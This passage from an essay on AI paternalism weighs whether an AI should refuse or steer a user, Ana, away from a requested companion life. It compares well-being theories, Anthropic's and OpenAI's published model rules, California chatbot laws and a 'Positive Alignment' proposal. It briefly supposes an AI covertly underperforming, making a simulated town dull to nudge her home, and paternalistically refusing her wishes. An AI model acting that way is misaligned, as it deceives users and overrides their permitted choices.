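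Someone can also reject objective lists and still favour refusal. A hedonist who was certain that Ana would be happier with Marek might want the AI to refuse her request. A desire theorist might agree if she had asked the AI in advance to refuse, as Odysseus asked his crew. But neither could support refusal if she would be happiest in the town and most wants to be there, even on reflection. The makers would need something like an objective list to say that refusal is better for her in that case.

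### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Companies that make general-purpose chatbots already have to choose among these responses. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, describe how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave. In the version online in May 2026, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and also give weight to their long-term flourishing. It should not encourage people to rely on it too much. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

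This is mostly an appeal to idealised preferences, and "on reflection" doesn't specify which idealisation counts, a problem Carlsmith raised in 2021. To avoid imposing one idea of the good, Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. People often see flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Ana's AI could have trouble avoiding both, because building the town may foster her isolation and lecturing her about it would be moralising.

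Anthropic does say clearly that if Claude declines all or part of a task, it should say so rather than secretly do a worse job. An AI that followed this rule couldn't make the harbour slightly dull in the hope that Ana would go home.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets a firmer rule, forbidding its models to engage in any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In OpenAI's example, a user feels she is falling in love with the chatbot and asks whether that is okay. The model may answer warmly that it is, as long as she isn't withdrawing from what matters in her life, but it may not tell her that it feels a special connection too and sees her as other people never could.

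OpenAI lets users override as many of its rules as possible, partly to avoid paternalism, but no user can waive this one because OpenAI gives it the highest rank. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 and clarified its rules on relationships with teenagers in August 2026. Neither announcement mentions relaxing the rule for adults. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

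Ana's partner might well break OpenAI's rule, because ten years with him could reduce her desire for human company. A desire theorist can defend the rule as protection against companies that shape people's wants to keep them as customers. This defence applies if Ana's AI steered her for a year, but not obviously if she had the idea herself. OpenAI could say that human relationships are good for her whether or not she wants them. Or it could say that a chatbot can't reliably tell the two cases apart, so one rule has to cover both. This last argument doesn't need an objective list of what is good for people, but it gets weaker as AIs get better at telling the cases apart.

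### Laws on companion chatbots

California's laws follow Mill fairly closely by informing adults and restricting what companies may offer children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the state's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, even if nobody designed them as companions. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI and have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content.

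On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It replaces the provisions for minors with much more detailed ones, most of which apply from July 1, 2027. Operators that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot, undergo independent audits, and turn off push notifications and the chatbot's long-term memory by default. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the bills Newsom signed also limit chatbot sessions.

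Under Adam's Law, operators must either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. Eichen and Leong note that in many other states, the protections for minors start only when an operator is aware of a user's young age or has grounds to realise it. Colorado's 2026 law also requires any conversational AI service open to the public to estimate users' ages. In California, an operator that identifies minors and keeps them out has to do little more than check ages and publish its method.

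At thirty-six, Ana could therefore have her partner under California's rules, as long as the company told her he was an AI. If it couldn't establish her age, it would have to give her the children's version, and by default her partner would not remember her from one conversation to the next. Even a law aimed only at children can restrict adults, who may have to give up some privacy to avoid the restrictions.

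### Aiming at flourishing

*Positive Alignment*, by researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, proposes that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It compares most current safety work to a psychology that studies only illness. An AI could obey every prohibition and still flatter people, distract them, or give them quick answers when they would have benefited more from understanding the subject. A doctor, by contrast, promotes the patient's health rather than merely following instructions.

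An obvious objection is that this builds one view of the good life into a product that a billion people use. The paper recommends combining hedonist, desire-based, objective-list and perfectionist theories rather than choosing among them. It also describes how researchers commonly measure flourishing, by health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character, and close relationships. Somebody has to decide how much weight each measure gets, and that decision can change which choice looks better. Suppose Ana scores 8, 9, 7, 6 and 1 on these in the harbour town, and would score 7, 5, 5, 6 and 5 at home. With equal weights, the town averages 6.2 and home 5.6. If close relationships count double, home averages 5.5 and the town about 5.3.

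The researchers warn against treating well-being as a single quantity to maximise, and against systems that push people towards hidden values and call it benevolence. They argue that users and communities should choose what the AI aims at. Some people may want an AI that just follows instructions, while others may authorise one to hold them to their long-term goals. The researchers call the second arrangement consented guidance, as opposed to "technocratic imposition".

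This answer works well for someone like Alice, who asked her AI to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. It also means that if Ana chooses the AI that follows instructions, she gets the harbour town, and the aim of flourishing makes no difference to her. That aim will mostly affect people who never make that choice, whom the default setting nudges. Group decisions complicate this, because Ana's village might vote for an AI that discourages harbour towns.

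The proposal also includes selecting training data that models good relationships and writing tests for flourishing. Developers would do much of this before Ana or any other user could choose. The researchers can fairly reply that existing systems have the same problem. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb but helps to optimise a factory farm already reflects somebody's values, and openly stated values are easier to dispute.

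Even a strong emphasis on autonomy isn't neutral. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, objects that Anthropic's constitution is aggressively "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) because it takes the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. Someone who thinks a person's life belongs partly to their family would find it odd for the AI to explain the harbour town carefully to Ana, wait a month and offer her a trial without ever asking her cousin.
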